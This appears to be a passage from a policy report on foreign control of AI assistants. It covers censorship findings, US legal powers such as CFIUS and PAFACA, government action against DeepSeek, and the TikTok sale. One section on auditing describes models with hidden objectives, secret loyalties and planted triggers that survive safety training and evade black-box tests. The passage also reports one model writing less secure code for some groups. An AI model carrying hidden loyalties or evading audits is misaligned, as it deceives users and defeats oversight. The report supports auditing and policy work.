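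Waight and colleagues showed that training data alone can slant a model's answers. They took Llama 2, a Meta model whose training data held little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of scripted state news. Nearly 80 per cent of the time, its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 examples, it described China as a democracy. They also found that commercial models could complete distinctive state media phrases 3 to 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that those models had learned from such text. Osmonbekov notes that this is not evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies.

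Chinese law works more directly. The rules on "core socialist values" took effect in August 2023, and they also require companies whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu looked for signs that these rules, and not only the data, cause the refusals:

- Data in Chinese should affect answers in Chinese most. The models did refuse more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and other models.
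- A general technical weakness should affect all topics. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and other models shrank.
- ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules, refused least. It also came out of a university, which might explain its openness just as well.

Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but say their study does not establish cause. The effects of law and data are also hard to separate in principle, because a company can obey the law by changing its data. China's internet regulator reported that during a 2025 campaign, BaiChuan stopped using questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages.

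Caution on the user's behalf could also explain the Oversight Board's results. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited the danger to the protester. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, because a model's account of its own behaviour is only a clue to what shaped that behaviour. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised the leaders of freer countries.

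In CFIUS's terms, a measured slant is evidence about vulnerability and perhaps consequence, though how much it changes users' opinions is a separate question. It provides little evidence about threat, which requires intent. A law that makes companies censor at home shows that a state can direct them, but not that it is using their models to mislead foreigners. Evidence of such use would have to come from orders, internal messages or intelligence.

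A ministry that only wants to avoid a slanted product needs to know whether the slant will go away, but it may not need to know the cause. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance of opinion embedded in them.

### Looking for hidden objectives

A model with a hidden objective can pass every test described so far. If it misbehaves only with a certain kind of user or document, a thousand matched questions that lack this trigger won't reveal the misbehavior. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the CCP, warned that Chinese models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The same is true of a tampered model from any country.

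In 2025 Marks and colleagues devised a game to measure how well auditors find hidden objectives. A red team trains a model to pursue one, and blue teams that don't know what it is try to discover it. The organisers know the objective, which nobody does when auditing a commercial model, and they can vary the blue teams' access to see which kinds help. Three of the four blue teams in the original game succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed.

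*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises other researchers' attempts to uncover a model's objective. Asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label, could recover it. Lamerton and Roger's own work studied secret loyalties, in which a model covertly favours a particular person or body while appearing normal. Testing the model from the outside rarely found the loyalty, and inspecting the training data worked better.

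A black-box audit uses only questions and answers, while a white-box audit also examines the model's weights, internal computation or training data. The table separates training data from the rest because a developer can grant one kind of access without the other.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Slant, refusals, and different treatment of different users | Behaviour that depends on a situation no tester tried |
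| Weights and internal computation | Traces of an objective that the model does not disclose | Objectives trained to escape the tools; the source of the problem |
| Training data | Suspicious examples, and sometimes who supplied them | Examples missing from the records; changes to prompts, tools or weights made outside training |

Anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight model without asking its maker, but the maker usually keeps the training data private. An auditor of a closed model needs the company's cooperation to see either. A government may therefore find it easier to examine a Chinese model it has downloaded than an American one that runs only on its maker's servers.

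White-box access has limits too. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which simple measurements of internal activity identified models with planted triggers, but it is still unclear whether these would work on a model trained to defeat them. Other researchers found that planted triggers could survive safety training, and that training meant to remove bad behaviour could instead hide it. Inspecting training data is hard because a few hundred harmful documents may lie among billions of harmless ones. A company might also hand over incomplete records, by accident or on purpose.

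### How much a test result should change an official's mind

The blue teams examined a model that had a hidden objective. Most models that a government tests are probably sound, so a result from a government test means something different.

Suppose 1 per cent of models are compromised. A test catches half of the compromised models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are compromised and the test flags 50 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound models. The chance that a flagged model is compromised is:

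$$\frac{50}{50 + 495} \approx 0.09$$

A flag therefore raises suspicion from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and ten out of eleven flagged models are sound. The test clears 9,405 sound models and the 50 compromised ones it missed, so the chance that a cleared model is compromised is:

$$\frac{50}{50 + 9405} \approx 0.005$$

The model was probably sound before the test, so a clean result lowers the probability that it has a slanted or hidden objective only from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

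The same test means more when there was already reason for suspicion, for example because investigators know that an intruder reached the training system.

| Suspicion before the test | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 53 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 81 per cent | 18 per cent |

A 9 per cent chance that a flagged model is compromised is too low to justify a ban, but it may justify demanding deeper access. Suppose a white-box audit catches 80 per cent of compromised models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of sound ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test. Of the 545 flagged models, it would flag 40 of the 50 compromised ones and about 10 of the 495 sound ones. A model flagged by both tests would then have about an 80 per cent chance of being compromised. Repeating the first test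 would help much less, because it would probably make the same mistakes again.

These error rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Researchers can measure how often an audit catches objectives that they planted themselves, but an intelligence service may hide its objectives better. If a test flags 5 per cent of compromised models and 5 per cent of sound ones, neither a pass nor a fail is evidence of whether a model is compromised. An official who receives a clean audit should therefore ask how the auditors know what their method would have caught.

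### The tested version and the deployed one

Even a perfect test applies only to the version tested. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, and it warns that tests through the developer's service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Pan and Xu used the developers' programming interfaces, which may not show what users of the consumer apps experience. When they tried the systems by hand, they found censorship of whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers.

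New model versions can change the results considerably. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent of the time, less than a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Waight and colleagues ran their audits in 2023 and 2024, two years before publishing them. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete state media phrases at substantially higher rates. They also complete ordinary web text at higher rates, so the increase may reflect better memory in general rather than a larger share of state media in their training data.

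A model can also change after it leaves its developer. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that companies can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A customer might then rely on a test of the original model without knowing how the supplier has altered it, or unknowingly buy a renamed version of a model they meant to avoid.

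The operator of a closed assistant can quickly rewrite its system prompt, so a useful test report gives the test date and identifies the exact weights, system prompt and connected tools. If the weights, prompt or tools later change, the old result is only a reason to expect a similar one, unless auditors test continuously or repeat the tests that the change could affect.

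## Choosing the legal power to act

A test showing that an assistant is slanted or writes unsafe code does not give an official the authority to act. The United States has no statute written for control of AI assistants, so officials have to use powers that Congress created for company takeovers, foreign apps, sanctions, exports and government purchasing. Each power applies only under certain conditions, and a serious danger may not meet any of them.

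### Reviewing a purchase

CFIUS can act only on covered transactions. The Congressional Research Service lists three kinds: deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business, some smaller investments in sensitive businesses, and certain land purchases.

The committee's regulations define control as the power to decide important matters for a business, such as selling its main assets or dismissing senior managers, whether or not the holder uses that power. An investor can gain control without a majority of the shares, through board seats, special shares, contracts or an informal agreement to vote together. A veto that only protects a small investor, for example against dilution of its shares, does not count as control.

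Since a reform in 2018 the committee has also been able to review investments that confer no control, if the American business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must gain at least one of these rights:

- access to technical information that is not public;
- a seat or an observer's place on the board, or the right to nominate someone to one;
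- a say in decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

The developer of a popular assistant could easily qualify because of its data. The regulations cover businesses that hold certain kinds of identifiable data, including health data, on more than a million people, and people tell assistants a great deal about their health. They also list private messages, but only those between users of a service whose main purpose includes such communication. Conversations with a chatbot may not count, because each involves only one person. If the data gives the committee jurisdiction over an investment, the committee can consider tampering as well as privacy.

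Sovereign wealth funds have bought into Anthropic, and whether the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review such a stake depends on its size and the rights that come with it. The committee cannot review a fund's purchase of 1 per cent of the ordinary shares with no special rights. It probably can if the fund also gets a board observer, though the fund may not have to report the deal. Filing is mostly voluntary, but it is compulsory if the business makes critical technology that needs an export licence, or if a foreign government gains a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business. Under the regulations, that means an investor acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes and a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent of the investor.

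Companies that do not file risk having the committee open a case years later. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, an American audiovisual equipment maker it had bought in 2020. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued to enforce the order. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* reports that a court has rejected the parent company's due process challenge and granted a preliminary injunction.

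After the first 45-day review, an investigation can take another 45 days, and the president then has 15 days to decide. The president can block a deal only if there is credible evidence of a threat and no other law gives adequate authority to address it.

### What CFIUS did in 2025

The committee reviewed 347 covered transactions in 2025. Of these, 207 were full notices and 140 were declarations, a short form that officials assess in 30 days. The total was 325 in 2024 and peaked at 440 in 2022, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). Some deals appear more than once because companies often withdraw a notice and file it again. Percentages in Kirkland & Ellis's analysis imply that the 207 notices covered roughly 170 separate deals.

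The committee investigated 114 of the notices. It cleared 15 deals with conditions and imposed conditions in ten other cases, including some deals that the companies abandoned. Companies abandoned ten deals in all, three for commercial reasons and seven because officials could find no conditions that would remove the risk or the companies refused those offered. The president prohibited two deals, but one, Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, later went ahead under a security agreement. Chinese investors filed 33 notices, more than investors from any other country, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada each had more separate deals.

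The committee also looks for deals that nobody reported. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. A small investment in an AI start-up could easily be among the thousands it never examined closely.

The committee does not publish details of individual cases, so it is unknown how many of the 347 transactions involved assistants. MLex (2026) reported in June that the committee's main concerns about AI were agents that can plan and carry out tasks, and the data centres that run them. Chris Pilkerton, who leads the committee's work at the Treasury, called AI "top of mind" and said officials ask how someone could turn a technology into a weapon.

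Mark Skerry, a lawyer who represents companies before the committee, expected it to look harder at how AI decides what people see on social media. He said a slight adjustment could change how a large part of the population understands an issue. This is one practitioner's forecast, and it is about social media feeds, not AI assistants.

### Powers that do not need a purchase

PAFACA, the 2024 law that forced the sale of TikTok, also lets the president designate other apps. The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025) explains that once an app is designated, American companies may not provide services to distribute, maintain or update it unless its owner makes a qualified divestiture. The law applies to apps controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

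The Commerce Department has a broader power over foreign technology supply chains. It can prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the technology poses an undue or unacceptable risk. "Transaction" is defined unusually broadly and includes use, software updates and offering apps for consumers to download. In 2024 the department used this power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software to Americans and, about two months later, from sending updates to existing customers.

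Commerce's rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block payments, property and other dealings that involve foreign interests. Two of its exceptions matter for a chatbot. The president may not use the act to stop personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of information in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied on these exceptions when they halted the first Trump administration's orders against TikTok.

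Export controls apply to American technology that goes abroad or reaches foreign persons. They gave the government its power over Anthropic in June 2026. They can't keep a foreign assistant out of the United States, though the Commerce Department can use them to deny its developer advanced chips.

Procurement bans are the narrowest power and the easiest to use. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of agencies studies a supplier and can recommend an order to exclude it from government purchasing or remove its products. The Department of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The supplier does not have to come from a hostile country. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025)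 describes the first public order, which excluded Acronis, a Swiss software company. The government can also use its purchasing power against a domestic developer. President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

| Power | Trigger | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | A foreign person gains control of an American business, or certain rights in a sensitive one | The deal itself, through conditions, a prohibition or a forced sale | Foreign companies that buy nothing; American owners |
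| PAFACA's general track | The president finds that an adversary-controlled app of a defined type is a significant threat | App stores and hosting companies | Apps on which users cannot see one another's content; copies run by others |
| Commerce's supply-chain rules | Technology from an adversary's jurisdiction poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Sales, updates, app distribution, hosting and use | Suppliers in friendly countries; perhaps information |
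| Emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Payments, property and business dealings | Information and personal communications |
| Export controls | American technology goes abroad or to a foreign person | Chips, software and, since June 2026, access to models | Foreign products that enter the United States |
| Procurement and device bans | Officials or legislators judge a supplier too risky for government | Government systems and contractors | Private use |

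### A foreign chatbot that bought nothing

CFIUS could review TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, because it had bought Musical.ly, an app with an American business. In January 2025, DeepSeek released an app, a website and downloadable weights, and its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart that month. CFIUS had no transaction to review because DeepSeek had reached American users without buying an American company.

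Some members of Congress want to close part of this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, they complain that Chinese investments in new operations can fall outside the committee's authority. In August 2026 the administration said it would work with Congress to monitor certain greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds a new operation instead of buying an existing one. Such monitoring would help with a Chinese data centre in Ohio, but not with a chatbot that runs on servers in China and has no operation in America.

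PAFACA looks more promising because it doesn't require a purchase. But the app's operator has to be a "covered company", a term Congress defined with social media in mind. The table applies each part of that definition to DeepSeek's own chatbot.

| What the law requires | Does DeepSeek meet it? |
|---|---|
| The company operates a website or application, directly or through an affiliate | Yes |
| A user can create an account to generate, share and view text, images, video or similar content | Yes for generating and viewing; sharing depends on the product's features |
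| It had more than a million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the president's decision | Yes; the law does not require the users to be American |
| At least one user can generate or distribute content that other users can view | Only if the product has a sharing or group feature |
| At least one user can view content that other users generated | Only if the product has a sharing or group feature |
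| Its main purpose is not to post product, business or travel reviews | Yes |

The law covers only a company that meets every condition. pamannai's *Can DeepSeek Be Banned in the US* argues that the law does not apply to DeepSeek, mainly because of this requirement. A person who asks DeepSeek a question gets a private answer that no other user sees. If Congress had joined the conditions with "or", DeepSeek would easily have qualified.

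Sharing features weaken this argument. If a chatbot lets a user publish a conversation at a link that other account holders can open, that feature alone might be enough, because the law, read literally, requires only one user who can distribute content and one who can view it. A company's lawyers could reply that the model wrote most of the conversation, and that the last condition requires content generated by *users*. But the user wrote the questions, and the law sets no minimum amount of text.

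A group chat is a clearer case. If five colleagues plan a trip with an assistant in the same conversation, each reads what the other four type, and it would be hard to argue that those messages are not user content.

The literal reading would also cover a spreadsheet program with a "share" button, so a court might ask whether sharing is a real part of the service or an incidental extra. An assistant's developer could also remove its share button as soon as the president proposed a designation, without changing how the model answers. A test that depends on this feature has very little to do with the danger posed by an assistant's owner.

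ByteDance would not have this defence, because the law names it and TikTok directly, and the conditions in the table apply only to companies the law does not name. If ByteDance offered its Doubao chatbot to Americans, the law could cover the app even if it had very few users and gave them no way to share content.

If DeepSeek did qualify, the president would have to publish a notice and send Congress a public report at least 30 days before making a decision. The restrictions would begin 270 days after the decision, so the process would take at least 300 days. DeepSeek could replace its model several times in that period. An app store that then kept offering the app could owe up to $5,000 for each American user who obtained it, or up to $5 billion for a million users. The website could stay available if no American company hosted it.

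The law also doesn't cover most of the people who run DeepSeek's weights themselves, because it applies to applications that the foreign company operates, directly or indirectly. When an American firm builds an app on R1 and runs it on its own servers, the American firm is the operator.

Commerce's supply-chain power fits the case better because it has no requirement about user content. Commerce stopped Kaspersky's updates and could try to stop DeepSeek's. It could also order app stores to drop the app and forbid American companies to host the service. Its definition of a transaction might even cover an American firm's use of the downloaded weights. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, points out that open-source software escapes the rules on investment because people can use it without any transaction. Even under Commerce's wider definition, officials would struggle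 to enforce an order against the weights, because anyone can download and copy them for free.

The exception for information could also prevent the government from restricting a Chinese chatbot. The chatbot's answers are text sent from a server in China to a reader in America, which looks much like importing information. The government could reply that it was restricting software and a data-collecting service, and that any effect on information was incidental. TikTok won on this point in 2020, but its case concerned videos made by people, and judges could see machine-written answers differently.

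Using any of these powers would raise constitutional objections. *If Biden Knocked Tiktok, Can Trump Deep-Six DeepSeek?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the case for a ban is stronger for DeepSeek than it was for TikTok, because people tell a chatbot trade secrets and legal problems, and because it has no video creators whose free speech a ban would restrict. This seems right about creators, but it leaves out readers' right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on that right to strike down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The absence of creators also makes a ban easier to defend in court, but it may put a chatbot outside the one law Congress wrote for banning foreign apps.

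### What governments have done about DeepSeek

American governments have mostly banned DeepSeek from their own systems, using the power that raises the fewest legal questions. Governors moved first. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes early action by the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas that would have covered other Chinese models too. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* gave state employees and contractors until 12 February 2025 to delete DeepSeek's apps from government devices. It also banned anyone from downloading or using the apps on the state's wireless networks, which would include visitors on their own phones.

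In the defence authorisation law of December 2025, Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems (reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). Contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The ban covers "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek, so it includes downloaded weights. It also covers AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies in which High Flyer holds at least 20 per cent. The secretary may extend the ban to other AI companies based in China, and may grant waivers for research, testing, intelligence work and critical missions.

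A separate section covers the intelligence agencies and has a narrower definition. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, it requires the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems. An analyst who ran the weights on an agency's own server might argue that this was neither the application nor the service, an argument a soldier could not make under section 1532.

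Civilian agencies came last, when DHS ordered them on 24 July 2026 to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. DHS did not publish the order until October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies could apply for an exception within 60 days, with a "compelling justification", and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, decides each request. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that some agencies, including the Commerce Department and the Navy, had already banned DeepSeek from government devices.

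The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This is its most ambitious part and the hardest to carry out, because an agency can delete the DeepSeek app but may not know that a supplier's help-desk tool runs on DeepSeek's R1 model under another name. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, likewise calls such products a major tracking challenge.

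DHS's stated reasons support some parts of the order better than others. DHS warns that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to company systems, and that the app may send sensitive data there. None of this applies to weights running on an American server with no connection to China. For those weights, the relevant warning is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CrowdStrike's finding that R1 writes less secure code for some groups partly supports that concern, but does not show that anyone planted the flaws.

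In September 2026 American security agencies also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting huge quantities of output from American models to train their own. The order rightly does not cite this accusation, because copying a competitor is a different kind of harm and does not show whether the resulting assistant endangers its users.

Ordinary Americans can still use DeepSeek because the order does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen notes. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), supply-chain orders do not require anyone outside the federal government to remove a product, except contractors and subcontractors. Procurement bans can therefore reduce the risk of espionage and sabotage in government, where a tampered assistant could do great damage. But they do almost nothing to limit influence on public opinion, because the people an assistant might persuade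 mostly use their own phones.

Several other bills would have taken different approaches. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* records a Senate proposal for the kind of removal that DHS has since ordered. The U.S. Senate's *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) would extend the ban to work on any federal contract. It would also require the Commerce Department to report on AI platforms from China and other adversaries, including their use for propaganda and the censorship laws that apply to them. That report would be useful with or without the ban, since DHS's stated reasons concern data and software security. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

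The harshest proposal, which would punish Americans who aid the development of AI in China, shows how easily a ban can be too broad. Tech.co's *No, Using DeepSeek Won't Land You in Jail… Yet* suggests that, on a broad reading, even typing a question into DeepSeek might count as aid, because the company could use the question to improve its model. Prosecutors would be unlikely to pursue such a case, but users should not have to depend on their restraint.

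European regulators used data protection law, which does not depend on a purchase, user content or an emergency. It applies to a foreign company that offers a service to people in the European Union, even if the company has no office there. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority became the first in the West to ban DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). DeepSeek had answered the authority's questions inadequately and claimed that EU law did not apply to it. Investigations followed in Ireland, France, Spain, Poland and several other countries. South Korea's regulator had the app withdrawn from stores in February 2025 over similar concerns, and downloads resumed about two months later.

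That outcome in South Korea also shows the weakness of this approach. A company can satisfy a privacy regulator by changing its data policy without changing the model's training, system prompt or updates. This solves the problem that the privacy law covers but leaves the same party in control of the assistant's answers.

### Investment review in Britain, the European Union and China

Other countries' investment reviews also require a deal, but they define it differently. Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 requires a buyer to notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive sectors, including parts of AI. Ministers can also call in smaller purchases for review if they give the buyer material influence. The law applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, so it could address a risk that CFIUS cannot, such as a domestic owner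 with ties to a hostile state. Faegre Drinker's *The Intel Report* (2026) notes that Britain has since adjusted which deals it screens.

The British law covers assets too, including software and technical knowledge. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, although the deal would have given the company no stake in the university. A similar licence for a model's training code could give a foreign customer much of what it would gain by buying the developer.

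In the European Union, each member state decides whether to block an investment, and the European Commission can only give an opinion. Some members had no screening system for years. A reform that EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 requires every member to have one that covers critical technologies such as AI. An assistant's developer would still face different officials in Paris and Dublin, who could reach different conclusions about the same buyer, and the weakest review may matter most because the service works across the whole Union.

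China reviews foreign investment for security as well, but its response to Meta's purchase of Manus drew on a wider set of powers. Manus makes AI agents. Its Chinese founders started the company in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced the acquisition in December 2025. The next month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment.

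The deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, but the ministry treated it as its concern because of where the technology was developed. A start-up that moves to another country may therefore remain within reach of the one it left, especially if its founders or engineers have family, property or colleagues there. To learn which governments can compel an assistant's developer, a reviewer should ask where the company and its technology came from, as well as where the company is now registered.

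## Forcing a change of owner, as with TikTok

A government that distrusts an assistant's owner but does not want to ban the product can demand a new owner, as the United States did with TikTok. That deal closed on 22 January 2026, nearly five and a half years after President Trump's first orders in August 2020. Within six weeks, opponents went to court, arguing that the deal violates the law that forced it.

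### The agreement that officials rejected

In 2019 CFIUS began questioning ByteDance about its purchase of Musical.ly. On 1 August 2020 the committee concluded that TikTok could not reduce the risk enough, and referred the case to President Trump, who issued two orders that month. The first, on 6 August, relied on emergency economic powers, and judges blocked it. The second, on 14 August, followed from the committee's review and required ByteDance to sell everything that supported TikTok's American operations and give up its American users' data. ByteDance challenged that order too, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court paused the case in February 2021 so that the new Biden administration could negotiate.

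TikTok sent its last proposal in August 2022, after at least 14 meetings or calls. It was a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which a company accepts security conditions instead of a ban or a sale. It had three main parts:

- A separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would protect American users' data and monitor the platform. The government would approve its key managers.
- ByteDance could see Americans' personal data only under limited exceptions. It would still receive public posts and some other categories, such as encrypted phone numbers.
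- Oracle, an American software and cloud company, would store the data and inspect the app's source code. The government could order a temporary shutdown in certain circumstances, for example if TikTok released code that nobody had inspected.

Officials thought this left ByteDance with too much control. Its executives could still direct the American business, and some American data would still reach China. Oracle would check the code, but TikTok's own witnesses said ByteDance would remain "completely in control of developing the Source Code", including the recommendation engine.

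The proposal gave Oracle 180 days for its initial review. After long technical discussions with Oracle, officials doubted that the review would be good enough. TikTok's engineers, some of them in China, change the code continually, so by the time an inspector finishes reading one version, there is a newer one to review.

Officials also concluded that even if Oracle verified every line of code, China could exert influence through the app's commercial features. The court's opinion does not list these features, but a plausible example is the tool TikTok staff use to promote chosen videos. An inspector would see nothing wrong with the tool's code, because it would not show whether an employee had promoted a video to please an advertiser or a government. An assistant with sponsored answers or preferred news partners would have the same weakness.

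The emergency shutdown did not reassure officials either, because they could not order it based on their own judgment of the danger. They also thought they lacked the access and staff to detect violations. The appeals court later had the opposite concern, that the shutdown power would involve the government in running a communications platform day to day. It compared the arrangement to the post office's control over foreign propaganda, which the Supreme Court ended in 1965.

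TikTok adopted some of the measures voluntarily. The government's distrust came partly from reporting by *Forbes* that ByteDance employees had misused American data even after the new subsidiary existed.

### What the government knew about manipulation

The government acknowledged in court that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. It pointed out instead that Chinese law obliges companies to help with intelligence work, and that ByteDance's Beijing office had a Communist Party committee of at least 138 employees in 2022, some of them senior managers. It also reported that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's request. TikTok never squarely denied having manipulated content at China's direction, and the appeals court called its silence "striking".

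In CFIUS's terms, this evidence concerns China's capability and the company's likely obedience, but it does not show an operation against Americans. The court suggested that the lack of such evidence might reflect the limits of what the U.S. government could monitor. That may be true, but officials could say the same of any service they cannot monitor, so the argument does not strengthen the case against a particular one. The reported censorship abroad is better evidence because it concerns what the company did when China's government asked.

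### The 2024 law and the two judgments

Congress then made the decision itself by passing PAFACA, which large majorities of both parties supported and President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to complete a qualified divestiture of TikTok. Otherwise, American app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app.

A sale qualifies only if the president, after consulting the relevant agencies, determines that it would end the foreign adversary's control of the app and rule out any "operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates under adversary control. Such relationships include cooperation on operating a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. TikTok (2024) argued in its petition to the court that ByteDance had no real choice because it could not make such a sale. The government did not dispute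 that 270 days was too short for one.

The government defended the law as a way to stop China from collecting Americans' data and to stop it from secretly manipulating what Americans see. American courts apply a stricter test to a law that burdens speech when the law depends on the speech's content. That test, strict scrutiny, requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive option would work about as well. Intermediate scrutiny requires only that the law serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

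| | D.C. Circuit, 6 December 2024 | Supreme Court, 17 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test applied | Strict scrutiny, which it assumed without deciding | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Data collection | Enough to uphold the law | Enough to uphold the law |
| Covert manipulation of content | Also enough by itself | Left undecided |

The appeals court held that the law targeted hidden control, not any opinion. The law would end only China's power to secretly alter which videos TikTok showed. Americans could still read and share as much Chinese propaganda as they liked, and a new owner could show them exactly the same videos.

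The Supreme Court upheld the law without adopting that reasoning. It found that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. It justified even the ban on cooperating over the algorithm on that ground, because ByteDance used American users' data to train the algorithm in China. It added that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but praised the Court for not endorsing the manipulation argument. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'," he wrote. Newspapers and publishers decide what to run without explaining why, and Gorsuch thought Americans kept that right even if they exercised it together with a foreign adversary. The appeals court's reasoning suggests the reply that a company obeying secret orders from Beijing is not exercising its own discretion, but this reply requires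 proof of the orders, which nobody had produced in TikTok's case.

### What this means for a law about an assistant

A law forcing the sale of a foreign assistant would be safest in court if the government justified it by data collection. But that justification would not cover a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own computers. To act against that model's answers, the government would have to rely on the manipulation argument, which one appeals court has accepted and the Supreme Court has left open.

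The argument may also be harder to make for an assistant than for a feed, because a complaint that an assistant's own words lean towards Beijing looks very much like a complaint about opinions. The government would also have trouble showing large harm, because covert persuasion achieved little in the eight-week experiment. A law requiring a developer to change particular answers would be the most likely to be struck down, because it would regulate content directly. A law about who may control the assistant would at least take the same form as the TikTok law, which survived in court.

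Neither court considered sabotage. A rule against a foreign owner who could plant security flaws in generated software does not depend on anyone's views, so courts might well apply an easier test to it. For coding assistants, the risk of sabotage could be a better legal ground than either of the two used against TikTok.

It also matters who brings the challenge. The Supreme Court noted that foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights for what they do abroad, but TikTok could still sue through its Californian subsidiary. A foreign laboratory with no American company would depend more on its American users and business customers to bring the case.

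### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline in the United States on 18 January 2025 and returned within hours, after Trump, then president-elect, promised more time. The law allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that binding sale agreements are in place. According to *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (Ballou, 2026), a court filing for the deal's opponents, Trump granted five extensions during 2025 without that certification.

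With 170 million American users, the law's penalties could reach $850 billion, so app stores and hosts needed more than a promise. The Department of Justice therefore sent Apple a letter stating that the company had broken no law and waiving any claims against it. Google and Oracle also received letters. Rozenshtein (2025) objected in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the administration was setting aside an act of Congress because the president found it inconvenient.

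The delay probably affected the terms of the sale, too. ByteDance had a strong reason to accept a complete separation only while it would otherwise lose the American market. Once the president suspended the penalty, it could hold out for a deal that let it keep more. Any law that forces the sale of an assistant would have the same weakness, since its force depends on the president's willingness to let a popular product be shut down.

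### Who owns the joint venture

On 25 September 2025 Trump approved a framework for a sale and declared that the sale would count as a qualified divestiture once the parties had signed the detailed agreements. The resulting company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced the deal on 22 January 2026.

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
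| MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that also invested in Anthropic | 15% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |
| Others | 5% |

The law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if people or firms based in the adversary country own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. ByteDance's stake is 19.9 per cent, just below that threshold. But a company also counts as controlled if it is subject to the "direction or control" of such a person or firm, whatever their shareholding.

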